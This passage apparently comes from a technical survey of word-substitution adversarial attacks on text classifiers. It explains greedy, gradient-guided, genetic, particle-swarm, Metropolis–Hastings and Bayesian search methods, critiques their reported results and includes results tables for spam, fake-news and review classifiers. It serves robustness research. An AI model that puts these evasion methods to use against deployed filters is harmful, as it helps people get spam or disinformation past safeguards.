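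The paper presents perplexity only in graphs, for 20 examples. Perplexity was generally lower for Global Search, and it rose for both methods when they could change more words. When Tsai and colleagues allowed more distant replacements, perplexity rose for Greedy Search but fell for Global Search. They suggest that Global Search then needed fewer changes.

These results don't show that gradients made the difference. Greedy Search goes through the review from left to right and accepts any swap that helps, so it can use up its budget on unimportant words near the beginning. The ranked searches in TextFooler and PWWS avoid this problem without gradients.

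### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei and colleagues asked when a greedy search must come close to the best possible attack. f(A) is the highest probability of the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in A. Finding the set of at most m positions that maximizes f is NP-hard in general.

Lei and colleagues' proof turns the subset-sum problem into an attack. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the text has three words with vectors 3, 5 and 8, and the attacker can replace any of them with a word whose vector is 0. The classifier adds up the vectors and gives its highest score when the total is exactly 11. The best attack replaces the second word, leaving 3 + 8 = 11, which solves the subset-sum problem. The paper calls this classifier convex, but a score that peaks at the target is concave. Such a score is easy to maximise when inputs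 can vary continuously, so the difficulty comes from having to choose whole words.

Greedy search does have a guarantee if f is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Adding a position to a small set must help at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

> f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y), for every X contained in Y and every position i outside Y

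The function f also never decreases when the set grows, because the attacker can always leave the extra words unchanged. For any function with both properties, a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement.

This number comes from how much each step shrinks the gap between the current value and the best possible value. Adding all m positions of the best solution would close the gap, and under diminishing returns their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. At least one of them therefore closes at least 1/m of the gap on its own. Greedy search picks the position with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

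The toy case violates diminishing returns, because changing "film" gains only 0.02 on its own but 0.30 once "great" has become "fine".

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the increase in probability, not to whether the label flips. In the toy case, the probability of "negative" starts at 0.10. Greedy search with two changes raises it by 0.35, and the best pair raises it by 0.45. Greedy search thus achieves 78% of the best increase, but only the best pair flips the label. From this starting point, a guarantee of 63% ensures a flipped label only when the best attack would raise the probability to at least about 0.73.

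The greedy search that attackers run also differs from the one in the theory. Because f uses the best combination of words, an attacker computing it for a new set would have to reconsider the words already chosen at the other positions. Practical greedy attacks keep those words fixed to save queries.

### Two theorems about simplified networks

Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for simplified versions of two common text classifiers.

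Their first theorem concerns a CNN. Each filter in the network computes a score for every window of neighbouring words, and the network keeps only the filter's highest score. It then adds up these maxima, each multiplied by an output weight. Maxima produce diminishing returns because a second word that triggers a filter helps only if it beats the score already reached. The theorem needs these conditions:

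- The windows do not overlap.
- No output weight is negative.
- No permitted swap lowers the response of any filter.
- The network has no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and no softmax at the end.

These conditions are restrictive, and they still aren't sufficient for windows of several words. The proof covers one-word windows and treats longer windows as single units, which works only if the attacker replaces a whole window at a time. Suppose a filter responds to a two-word phrase but to neither word alone. Inserting the first word gains nothing and inserting the second gains the filter's full response, so returns increase. The CNN in the experiments used three-word windows.

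The second theorem concerns a recurrent network whose hidden state, the memory it carries from word to word, is a single number. The weights on that number must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows. Each swap pushes the hidden state towards the flatter part of the curve, so later swaps have less effect. Most real networks don't satisfy these conditions. ReLU is not concave, tanh is concave only for positive inputs, and the LSTM in the experiments had 512 hidden units rather than one.

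Leaving out the softmax also matters, because the softmax can produce increasing returns even when swaps don't affect each other. Suppose that two swaps each add 1 to the raw score for "negative", relative to the score for "positive". If the probability of "negative" starts at 0.10, the first swap raises it to 0.23 and the second to 0.45, so the gains are 0.13 and 0.22. This happens whenever the probability is well below one half, which is where most attacks begin. An attacker with two labels could apply the theory to the raw scores instead, but the guarantee would then be about raw scores rather than probabilities.

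The theorems therefore guarantee that greedy search does fairly well in some idealised cases, but they don't explain its success against the classifiers people use.

### Changing up to five words per step

The word-level attack that Lei and colleagues built uses gradients to choose positions and queries to choose words. Each step works as follows:

1. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to every word's vector.
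2. The attack selects the five words with the longest gradients.
3. It builds every combination of their permitted replacements, including combinations that leave some of the five unchanged.
4. It queries the model with all of these texts and keeps the best one.

The attack repeats these steps until it has raised the wrong label's probability to 0.7 or changed the permitted share of words. The idea comes from coordinate descent, an optimisation method that changes a few variables at a time. In that method, updating the variable with the largest gradient is provably faster than updating one at random.

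This design avoids the problem with distant words, because the model scores the actual texts. It can also find swaps that work only together. In the toy case, a step that covered "charming", "film" and "great" would try all eight texts, including the one that combines P and F. But the length of a gradient measures only how sensitive the model is to changes in a word's vector along the gradient, and the word may have no synonym in that direction.

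The number of combinations could make the attack slow. Lei and colleagues allow up to 15 replacements per word, which gives up to 16⁵, or about one million, texts per step. Their attack was still several times faster than ordinary greedy search, so either the filters must have greatly shortened most lists or the code must have skipped many combinations.

The table compares three of the search methods on the same CNN, with the same candidate words and no sentence paraphrases. "Objective-guided greedy" is the search by Kuleshov and colleagues that tries every swap at every step. The gradient method uses the straight-line estimate. Each cell gives the success rates when the attack could change up to 5% and up to 20% of the words.

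| Dataset | Objective-guided greedy | Gradient method | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 26.2%; 28.4% | 9.9%; 12.8% | 39.7%; 45.4% |
| Spam e-mails | 5.1%; 24.9% | 0.9%; 3.4% | 12.9%; 45.3% |
| Yelp | 12.7%; 45.0% | 4.2%; 9.1% | 20.7%; 55.9% |

At the 20% limit, the gradient-guided search took between a fifth and just over a quarter as long as objective-guided greedy search. The gradient method was the fastest of the three but had by far the lowest success rates, as expected if its estimates are poor for real synonyms.

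The advantage over objective-guided greedy is harder to interpret because the CNN kept a dropout rate of 5% during the attack, so its score for the same text could vary slightly each time. This noise can hide the effect of a single swap, and objective-guided greedy has to choose swaps one at a time. Changing five words at once has larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from the noise. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains their results. The gap might be smaller for most classifiers, which don't use dropout after training.

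### Adding paraphrased sentences

The full attack by Lei and colleagues paraphrases whole sentences before it replaces individual words. A model trained on paraphrases generates new versions of each sentence, and a greedy search picks among them using the classifier's scores. This search doesn't use gradients because a paraphrase can change the number of words, and a gradient may then no longer match the right position.

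The table compares this joint attack with their rerun of Kuleshov's greedy search. The joint attack could change up to 20% of the words and paraphrase up to 20% of the sentences (60% for spam), while the greedy search could change up to 50% of the words. The cells give percentage accuracy.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Joint attack | Greedy, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, CNN | 93.1 | 35.4 | 70.5 |
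| Fake news, LSTM | 93.3 | 16.5 | 22.8 |
| Spam e-mails, CNN | 99.1 | 48.6 | 63.5 |
| Spam e-mails, LSTM | 99.7 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Yelp, CNN | 93.6 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4 | 30.0 | 29.2 |

The joint attack was stronger in five of the six cases, with the largest differences on the CNN. Much of its strength came from the paraphrases, so these results are poor evidence about word-level attacks. Against the LSTM on Yelp reviews, changing 10% of the words succeeded only about 5% of the time, but paraphrasing 60% of the sentences first raised the success rate to almost 60%.

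Some paraphrases make only trivial changes, such as adding or removing a space, but others change the meaning. In a news article about the 2016 Brussels attacks, one paraphrase turned men who "played a part" in the bombings into people who "took a shot" in them.

In a small study of the joint attack's texts, five people each read 60 texts, half of them altered. They labeled each text and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a human had written it. Their majority vote was correct for 50% of the altered news articles, 80% of the altered e-mails and 100% of the altered Yelp reviews. Lei and colleagues state that the raters did about as well on the original texts.

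The 50% on news is what random guessing would achieve with two labels. People may be unable to recognise fake news from the text alone, in which case the study cannot show whether the alterations preserved the correct label. The other percentages are based on very few texts, probably ten altered ones per dataset. The altered e-mails looked about as human as the originals, with average ratings of 3.10 and 3.23.

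Lei and colleagues also retrained the classifiers after adding correctly labelled, altered versions of 20% of the training texts to the training set, then ran the joint attack again. Accuracy under attack rose in all six cases. The smallest gain was on fake news with the CNN, from 35.4% to 40.0%, and the largest was on Yelp with the CNN, from 23.1% to 44.4%. For the LSTM, the gains were between 16 and 19 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly in five cases and fell from 99.7% to 99.5% in the other. The attack still succeeded against the retrained models on about half of the texts or more, even though the test used the same kind of attack that had produced the extra training data, which is the easiest case for a defence.

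### Optimising a distribution over words

Tsai's method shifts vectors freely and then has to find real words nearby. GBDA, introduced by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), keeps the optimisation closer to real words by adjusting probabilities instead of vectors. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary a probability at every position, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities until texts drawn from them fool the model.

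GBDA feeds the model a weighted average of token vectors at each position, instead of the usual single token. If a position has a probability of 0.7 for "great" and 0.3 for "fine", its vector is 0.7 times the vector for "great" plus 0.3 times the vector for "fine". The output then changes smoothly with the probabilities, so GBDA can compute gradients.

A blend of two words is still not a word, and the model might behave differently on it. GBDA reduces this problem with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. Let Θᵢⱼ be the adjustable score of token j at position i. Each time it computes the blend, the attack adds a random number gᵢⱼ to every score and sets the weights to:

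> weight of token j at position i = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

When the temperature T is low, one token gets nearly all the weight, and the random numbers determine which one. The model therefore mostly receives input close to a real text, and different texts appear in proportion to their probabilities. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proposed a probabilistic framework for attacks on text, including a learned attack named after the same technique.

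The attack minimises a sum of three terms:

> loss = margin by which the correct label leads + λ₁ × improbability of the text under a language model + λ₂ × difference in meaning from the original

The last term is one minus BERTScore. GBDA penalises odd or unfaithful texts but has no candidate sets and no fixed limit on the number of changes, so it can still make a swap that lowers the margin enough to outweigh the penalties. It starts near the original text by giving the original token at each position a score of 12 or 15 and all other tokens 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the original token then starts with a probability of about 76% or 98%.

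After 100 steps of gradient descent, the attack draws up to 100 candidate texts and stops at the first one that the model misclassifies. It cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. Attacking each input took about 20 seconds.

An attacker can also sample texts from the probabilities for a transfer attack. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier, then submitted up to 1,000 samples to a BERT classifier, using only its predicted labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack and the average number of queries.

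| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, transferred from GPT-2 | 8.8%; 107 | 2.6%; 43 | 8.5%; 116 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6%; 213 | 5.1%; 273 | 11.4%; 454 |
| TextFooler | 12.6%; 357 | 6.6%; 743 | 13.6%; 1,134 |
| BAE | 13.0%; 419 | 12.0%; 434 | 24.0%; 592 |

The transferred attack appears to outperform attacks that use the victim's probabilities, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The Yelp figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler are identical to those Li, Ma and colleagues published for a BERT classifier with a different clean accuracy, so the rows probably don't all describe the same victim. The query counts leave out the work on GPT-2, and the attacker needs a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. The transferred texts also seem to preserve less of the original meaning. On AG News, the encoder similarity to the original was 0.90 when GBDA attacked GPT-2 directly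 and 0.69 for the texts that fooled BERT.

Several published examples change the facts or even the correct answer. In a news item, accession talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona. In an entailment pair, the hypothesis changed from saying there is "no assigned value" for pesticide concentration to saying there is "varying assigned value". The premise refers to existing limits, so the original hypothesis contradicts it, but the new one may not. BERTScore penalises such swaps only mildly because most of the sentence stays the same.

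Guo and colleagues mention two other limitations of GBDA. It can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and it must optimise a score for every vocabulary token at every position, or about five million scores for a 100-token text on GPT-2.

### Later gradient methods

Other methods address parts of these problems. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduces a blank token that lets a white-box attack insert, delete and replace tokens. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) returns to moving embedding vectors and projects each result onto the closest token. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies Gumbel-softmax to pieces of words.

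In *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a masked language model proposes replacements for each position, as in BERT-Attack. The attack then optimises two sets of probabilities, one for whether each position changes and one for which candidate goes there. At every step it samples 20 texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients, and updates the probabilities, then adjusts them to keep the expected number of changes within the budget. Because the sampled texts contain whole words rather than blends of words, the gradients come from texts that the attacker could submit.

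Hou and colleagues compared several attacks on SST-2, allowing each to change at most 25% of the words. "Ranked greedy" uses the same candidates as TextGrad but ranks the words, then searches greedily, so the two differ mainly in their search. The first three columns give success rates, and the last gives the perplexity of the altered texts for BERT.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Perplexity |
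|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 23.3% | 18.4% | 278 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | not tested | not tested | 314 |
| Ranked greedy | 87.8% | 91.1% | 88.5% | 428 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 266 |

HotFlip's linear estimate did worst on all three models, consistent with its weak word-level results in 2017. GBDA was slightly less successful than ranked greedy search, which doesn't use gradients. GBDA was also slow, taking 11.4 seconds per text, compared with 3.7 for TextGrad and about one second for TextFooler.

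TextGrad's lead over ranked greedy search is good evidence that gradients can improve a search when the candidates are the same, but part of the lead may come from the choice of baseline. When attacks could change at most 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of texts and ranked greedy on 18.0%. In a 20-word sentence, that limit allows one change. A search that tries every swap would find the best one, while ranked greedy misses it whenever it ranks the wrong word first. Yoo and colleagues had found that thorough greedy search and beam search beat ranked searches on short texts, but Hou and colleagues did not include either in their comparison.

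TextGrad also wasn't always the strongest attack. On AG News, the query-based method BBA succeeded against BERT on 74.7% of texts, compared with 74.5% for TextGrad, and BBA's texts had about half the perplexity of TextGrad's.

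## Population search and random sampling

In the toy case, greedy search picks "quaint" first and keeps only that one text, so it misses the solution, which combines "picture" with "fine". A population search keeps dozens of altered texts, including some with poor scores, and builds new texts from them. A sampling search keeps one text but chooses its changes partly at random, so it sometimes skips the swap that looks best.

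Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, count how few texts a ranked greedy search can reach. Let |Cᵢ| be the number of options at position i, including the original word. Once the search has fixed its order, it can reach

> |C₁| + … + |Cₙ| − n + 1 texts, out of |C₁| × … × |Cₙ|

In the toy case, that is four texts out of eight, and PF is not among them if the search starts with "charming". For 100 words with five substitutes each, it is 501 out of about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. A population search can in principle reach any text in the full set, but there is time to test only a few thousand.

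### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. They treat each altered text as an individual whose fitness is the probability the victim model assigns to the wrong label.

New variation comes from mutation, which changes one word. The attack picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. It then queries the model with up to four candidates for that word and inserts the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability. The whole attack works as follows:

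1. It mutates the original text 60 times to create the first generation.
2. It compares the fitness of all 60 texts. If the fittest one has flipped the label, the attack returns it.
3. Otherwise, it copies the fittest text unchanged into the next generation.
4. It fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it draws two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. The child takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability, a step known as crossover, and then mutates.
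5. It returns to step 2 and gives up after 20 generations.

In the toy case, suppose that the first generation contains 20 copies each of the texts with Q, P and F. Their fitness values are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.25, so P is the weakest, but the attack still draws it as a parent 18% of the time. If it crosses "a charming picture with great acting" with "a charming film with fine acting", the parents differ at two positions, and four children are equally likely:

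| Word from P's text or F's text | Child | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "film" and "great" | the original text | 0.90 |
| "picture" and "great" | P | 0.88 |
| "film" and "fine" | F | 0.75 |
| "picture" and "fine" | PF | 0.45 |

The last child flips the label. Any one child has only a 3% chance of coming from these parents and inheriting both swaps, but the chance of at least one such child among 59 is about 87%. Mutation can also produce PF by adding F to a text that already contains P. Both routes depend on the population still containing P after the first step. A drawback of mutation is that it can change "charming" in a child that already has both swaps. The label stays flipped, at 0.40, but the text then has one more change than it needs.

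Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. They cut the reviews to 100 words and allowed changes to up to 20% of the words. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Their baseline, which applied the same mutation repeatedly to a single text, succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words.

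The paper attributes the difference between the genetic attack and the baseline to the population, but the baseline was weak. It picked words at random instead of looking for important ones. It changed 19% of words on average, which is close to the limit, so it probably reached the limit on many reviews. It also made only 80 queries (20 mutations with four candidates each), while the genetic attack can make nearly 5,000.

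### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a population method modelled on flocks of birds. In the original version, each particle is a point moving through continuous space. Its velocity pulls it towards the best point it has found and the best point any particle has found.

Zang and colleagues adapted this to text. A particle's position is now an altered text, and its score is the probability of the wrong label. Since a text can't move part of the way from one word to another, the velocity determines the probability that a word changes. Each particle has a velocity v at each word position, which the attack updates as follows:

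> new v = ω × old v + (1 − ω) × [I(word in own best text, current word) + I(word in swarm's best text, current word)]
>
> I(a, b) = 1 if the two words are the same, and −1 if they differ

The weight ω, or inertia, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so velocities depend less and less on their earlier values.

The particle can then make two moves, first towards its own best text and then towards the swarm's best text. If it makes a move, it copies each word from that text with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Over the search, the probability of moving towards its own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best text rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the swarm's best text later.

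The signs in the printed update rule are probably reversed, because the rule as written works against this design. If a word with v = 0 at the start of the search differs from the corresponding word in both best texts, its new velocity is −0.4, so the particle copies the better text's word with a probability of only 40%. If the word matches both, the probability is 60%, but copying an identical word changes nothing.

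After moving, a particle may mutate by swapping one word at random. The probability is one minus twice the share of words already changed, so it is 80% when 10% of the words have changed and zero when half have. The search uses 60 particles, each starting as a copy of the original text with one random swap. It stops when any particle flips the label or after 20 rounds.

Mutation is essential in the toy case because the best text in the first round is Q, so the swarm pulls every particle towards the same swap that misleads greedy search. A particle still at P has changed one word in six and mutates with a probability of 67%. If it is equally likely to pick each of the three replaceable words, it has a 22% chance of reaching PF in that round. Unlike greedy search, the swarm can also undo a swap, because a particle that copies a word from a better text may get an original word back.

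### How much the swarm adds to the sememes

Zang and colleagues introduced swarm search with replacement words from HowNet, but they also tested each search method with each source of words. The table gives success rates for some of these combinations, omitting the two whose published figures are identical. "Greedy" is the search method from PWWS, and the LSTM is bidirectional.

| Dataset and model | WordNet, greedy | HowNet, greedy | WordNet, swarm | HowNet, swarm |
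|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 73.0% | 80.5% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| SST-2, BERT | 64.6% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 91.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.2% | 95.2% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 73.3% | 87.7% | 79.2% | 93.8% |

On SST-2, the combined gain from the two improvements about equals the sum of their separate gains. Against BERT, the success rate rises by 10.2 percentage points with HowNet alone, 16.3 with the swarm alone and 26.6 with both, so the better search helps more than the larger candidate sets. Against the LSTM, the gains are 14.4, 5.9 and 20.5, so the larger candidate sets help more. On IMDB, the combined gain is smaller than the sum because success rates are already close to 100%.

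The swarm also beat the genetic algorithm by 2.5 to 6.2 points in the same four settings when both used WordNet. Its lead over PWWS is less informative, because a more thorough greedy search might have done as well, and Zang and colleagues do not report how many queries each search used.

### Sampling fluent texts

Zhang and colleagues replaced the search for the best text with a random walk that favours good ones. Their attack, MHA, uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample from directly. The attacker first specifies how often the walk should visit each text x in the long run:

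> π(x) is proportional to LM(x) × p(y′ | x)

LM(x) is the probability of the text x under a language model, and p(y′ | x) is the victim model's probability for the wrong label y′. The walk should therefore mostly visit texts that are both fluent and misclassified.

At each step, MHA moves on to the next word of the text and proposes to replace it, insert a word there, or delete it. If g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x, MHA accepts the proposal with probability:

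> α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [π(x) × g(x′ | x)])

If it rejects the proposal, the text stays unchanged. The two g terms correct for some texts being more likely to be proposed than others.

Suppose that the current text is "a very charming film with great acting" and MHA proposes to delete "very". The shorter text is eight times as probable under the language model, and the probability of "negative" rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so π(x′) is 16 times π(x). The return move would have to insert "very" at the same place. Suppose that an insertion there picks "very" with a probability of 0.02, while a deletion has only one possible result. If insertions and deletions are equally common, then:

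> α = min(1, 16 × 0.02) = 0.32

MHA draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the word if the number is below 0.32. The ratio for the opposite move, adding "very" to the shorter text, is 1/0.32, or about 3.1, so MHA would always accept it.

MHA builds on a text generator introduced in *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which chooses each replacement word with a probability proportional to π of the resulting text. For replacements, the terms in the acceptance formula then cancel, so the ratio is 1. In the paper's paraphrasing experiments, the generator accepted every replacement but only 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions.

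This kind of replacement lets the walk get past the dead end in the toy case. Assume that all eight texts are equally fluent and that each position offers only the old word and the new one. At "charming", the probability of "negative" is 0.10 with the old word and 0.30 with "quaint", so the walk keeps "charming" 25% of the time. After one pass from left to right, the walk has an 11% chance of having reached PF and a 26% chance of having reached QPF, both of which flip the label.

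To limit the number of queries, MHA considers only 30 candidate words at each position. The black-box version chooses the words that best fit the text before and after the gap, as scored by a forward and a backward language model. The white-box version multiplies this score by the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction in which the swap would move the word's vector. It only replaces words, because the gradient of an insertion or deletion is hard to compute.

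Zhang and colleagues compared MHA with Alzantot's genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The victim was an LSTM with 83.1% accuracy.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| MHA, black-box | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| MHA, white-box | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |

The black-box version saved only 4% of the queries, and its texts were somewhat more fluent by this measure. The gradient was more useful because it cut queries by almost half.

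The white-box version accepted only 34.4% of its proposals, although it made only replacements. This is probably because the terms cancel only when the old word is also a candidate for the return move. A list of 30 words often won't contain the old word, and in the white-box version the list changes with the current word.

MHA also stops long before its walk could converge to the target distribution. It makes at most 200 proposals and returns the first text that flips the label. At 30 queries per replacement, 1,372 queries allow about 46 proposals, far too few for one pass through a full-length IMDB review. In practice, it is a randomised search that starts at the original text, and the short walk probably does much to keep the altered text close to the original.

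π(x) does not require the new words to mean the same as the old ones. On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues barred changes to sentiment and negation words, but MHA could still replace other words with unrelated ones, a problem they acknowledge. Yoo and colleagues object that this makes the comparison with the genetic attack unfair, since that attack has to choose among near-synonyms. They left MHA out of their own comparison because they could not replicate its results.

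Later attacks also used sampling. *Frauds Bargain Attack: Generating Adversarial Text Samples via Word Manipulation Process* (2023) randomly inserts, deletes and substitutes words, then uses a Metropolis–Hastings step to accept or reject the changes. Without that step, the attack succeeded less often and produced less fluent texts that were further from the originals. Quality improved as the share of substitutions rose, which suggests that insertions and deletions damage a sentence more. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, use two samplers. One looks for an adversarial text while varying the number of changed words, and the other makes the changes less noticeable.

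### What extra queries buy

Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search with the same candidates and constraints as the greedy and beam searches. They also fixed the original programs' crossover steps, which could produce texts that broke the constraints. The table gives success rates against BERT and the average number of queries per successful attack. Beam search kept eight texts at each step.

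| Dataset and candidates | Every swap at every step | Beam search | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, counter-fitted vectors | 20.6%; 35 | 21.8%; 175 | 21.8%; 516 | 21.8%; 2,413 |
| MR, HowNet | 78.6%; 214 | 81.2%; 632 | 80.0%; 1,670 | 82.4%; 2,039 |
| MR, WordNet | 59.4%; 69 | 65.8%; 303 | 65.6%; 1,063 | 65.4%; 2,078 |
| Yelp, counter-fitted vectors | 39.5%; 810 | 42.7%; 5,546 | 37.6%; 5,098 | 47.2%; 20,279 |
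| Yelp, HowNet | 93.2%; 3,668 | 95.6%; 19,810 | 89.3%; 11,015 | 96.6%; 62,346 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 63.2%; 1,480 | 67.3%; 9,674 | 62.1%; 8,257 | 74.9%; 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm loses most of the advantage that Alzantot and colleagues reported. In all three Yelp experiments, it did worse than a thorough greedy search that used one-sixth to one-third as many queries. Across the 15 experiments, it used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. It mutates randomly chosen words, so on a long review much of its search probably goes to words that hardly affect the label.

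On average, the swarm's success rate was 1.2% higher than beam search's, but it needed 6.3 times as many queries. That factor excludes one extreme case, which would raise it to 10.8. In the version by Yoo and colleagues, each mutation scores every possible swap in the text before choosing one, which explains much of the high query count on long reviews.

The swarm had a real advantage on some long texts that is not visible in the average. With WordNet candidates on Yelp, it succeeded 7.6 percentage points more often than beam search and 11.7 points more often than thorough greedy search, so greedy search missed a solution for many of these reviews. On the short MR reviews, the swarm's success rate was within about one point of beam search's for every source of candidate words.

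The swarm needs even more extra queries to improve on the ranked searches. With counter-fitted vectors on Yelp, deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of reviews with 189 queries, while the swarm's success rate was 13.5 points higher but took 107 times as many queries. At the cloud prices that Li and Yang estimated, a successful attack would cost about 10 to 20 cents with deletion ranking and $10 to $20 with the swarm. The choice of permitted words affected success far more than the choice of search. Keeping deletion ranking but switching to HowNet candidates and their looser constraints raised the success rate to 91.9% and only about doubled the number of queries.

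Yoo and colleagues also measured attack success under fixed query budgets, up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR. Ranked searches succeeded most often when the budget was small, but greedy and beam search surpassed them when it was larger. Both population methods succeeded less often.

A search that uses more queries doesn't necessarily change fewer words. On the Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully with WordNet candidates, beam search changed 4.5% of the words, the genetic algorithm 6.7%, and particle swarm search 9.7%. Deletion ranking changed 9.4% with a small fraction of the queries that particle swarm search used.

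### When a random search is enough

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that search methods can hardly be distinguished on such benchmarks. At the similarity threshold of 0.9 that Yoo and colleagues used, a word has an average of 0.72 neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, and even words with at least one neighbour average only 2.63. The other constraints remove some of these, leaving so few choices that almost any search will find the same texts.

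Berger and colleagues tested this with a simple random search on MR. It visits the words in random order, replaces each with a random candidate, and keeps the change if it helps. It makes repeated passes through the text and, unlike the other searches, may change the same word more than once. They ran every search with the strict constraints and again with the 50 nearest neighbours as candidates and no filters. The cells give success rates and queries, and the last column gives the share of words changed in the unconstrained runs.

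| Search | With constraints | Without constraints | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random swaps | 17.3%; 15 | 98.7%; 16 | 37.5% |
| Ranking by blanking out | 17.8%; 30 | 99.6%; 154 | 16.6% |
| Every swap at every step | 20.6%; 35 | 100.0%; 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Genetic | 19.4%; 2,659 | 99.6%; 2,579 | 10.3% |
| Swarm | 22.0%; 2,456 | 100.0%; 4,010 | 10.5% |

Under strict constraints, the swarm succeeded 4.7 points more often than random swaps but used over 160 times as many queries. Without constraints, every method succeeded almost every time, and the better searches only reduced the number of changes. Berger and colleagues conclude that the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for research on search methods.

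However, their experiments cover only the two extremes. The Yelp results with WordNet fall between them, with success rates of 54% to 75%, and the choice of search method made a clear difference there.

### Learning from earlier queries

Population searches use each score to select parents or the best texts, but they don't build a model of how the victim responds. Lee and colleagues' BBA, the query-based attack that slightly outperformed TextGrad on AG News, builds such a model using Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the texts already scored, predicts the scores of new texts and the uncertainty of each prediction, and uses both to choose the next query.

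The statistical model predicts similar scores for two texts that share most of their words. Each position i has a parameter βᵢ, and a difference at that position multiplies the similarity of the two texts by exp(−1/βᵢ). If changing a word hardly affects the score, the fitted βᵢ is large and the similarity barely drops. A small βᵢ marks an important word. BBA can therefore revise its estimates of word importance during the search, whereas a ranked search fixes them at the start.

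There are too many possible texts to model at once, so BBA divides a long text into blocks of neighbouring words and optimises one block at a time. After it finds an adversarial text, it looks for another with fewer changes. Lee and colleagues report that BBA had a higher success rate than recent baselines in every experiment, with fewer queries and fewer changed words. A search can thus explore combinations of swaps without using a large population.

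### An evolutionary attack from 2026

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a genetic attack that stores each individual as a list of changes instead of a full text. For example, one individual might change word 2 to "apples" and word 4 to "highly". Each individual in the first generation has up to five changes. A child inherits each of its parents' changes with 50% probability, and then mutates.

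Unlike Alzantot's mutation, GAversary's hides the chosen word and uses the vectors of up to four words on each side to find replacements that fit the gap. It then inserts the replacement that moves the model furthest towards a wrong answer.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by their gradients and replaces them with neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. The cells show the percentage accuracy under attack, the share of words changed and the number of queries.

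| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, CNN | 76.8 | 44.3; 13.7%; 16 | 27.6; 12.9%; 59 | 5.8; 21.4%; 92 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 59.8; 12.0%; 18 | 36.5; 13.7%; 63 | 19.5; 20.7%; 133 |
| AG News, CNN | 91.6 | 82.2; 8.5%; 27 | 73.9; 6.7%; 114 | 56.9; 13.1%; 204 |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1 | 82.9; 7.7%; 27 | 81.6; 7.3%; 123 | 73.2; 12.3%; 218 |

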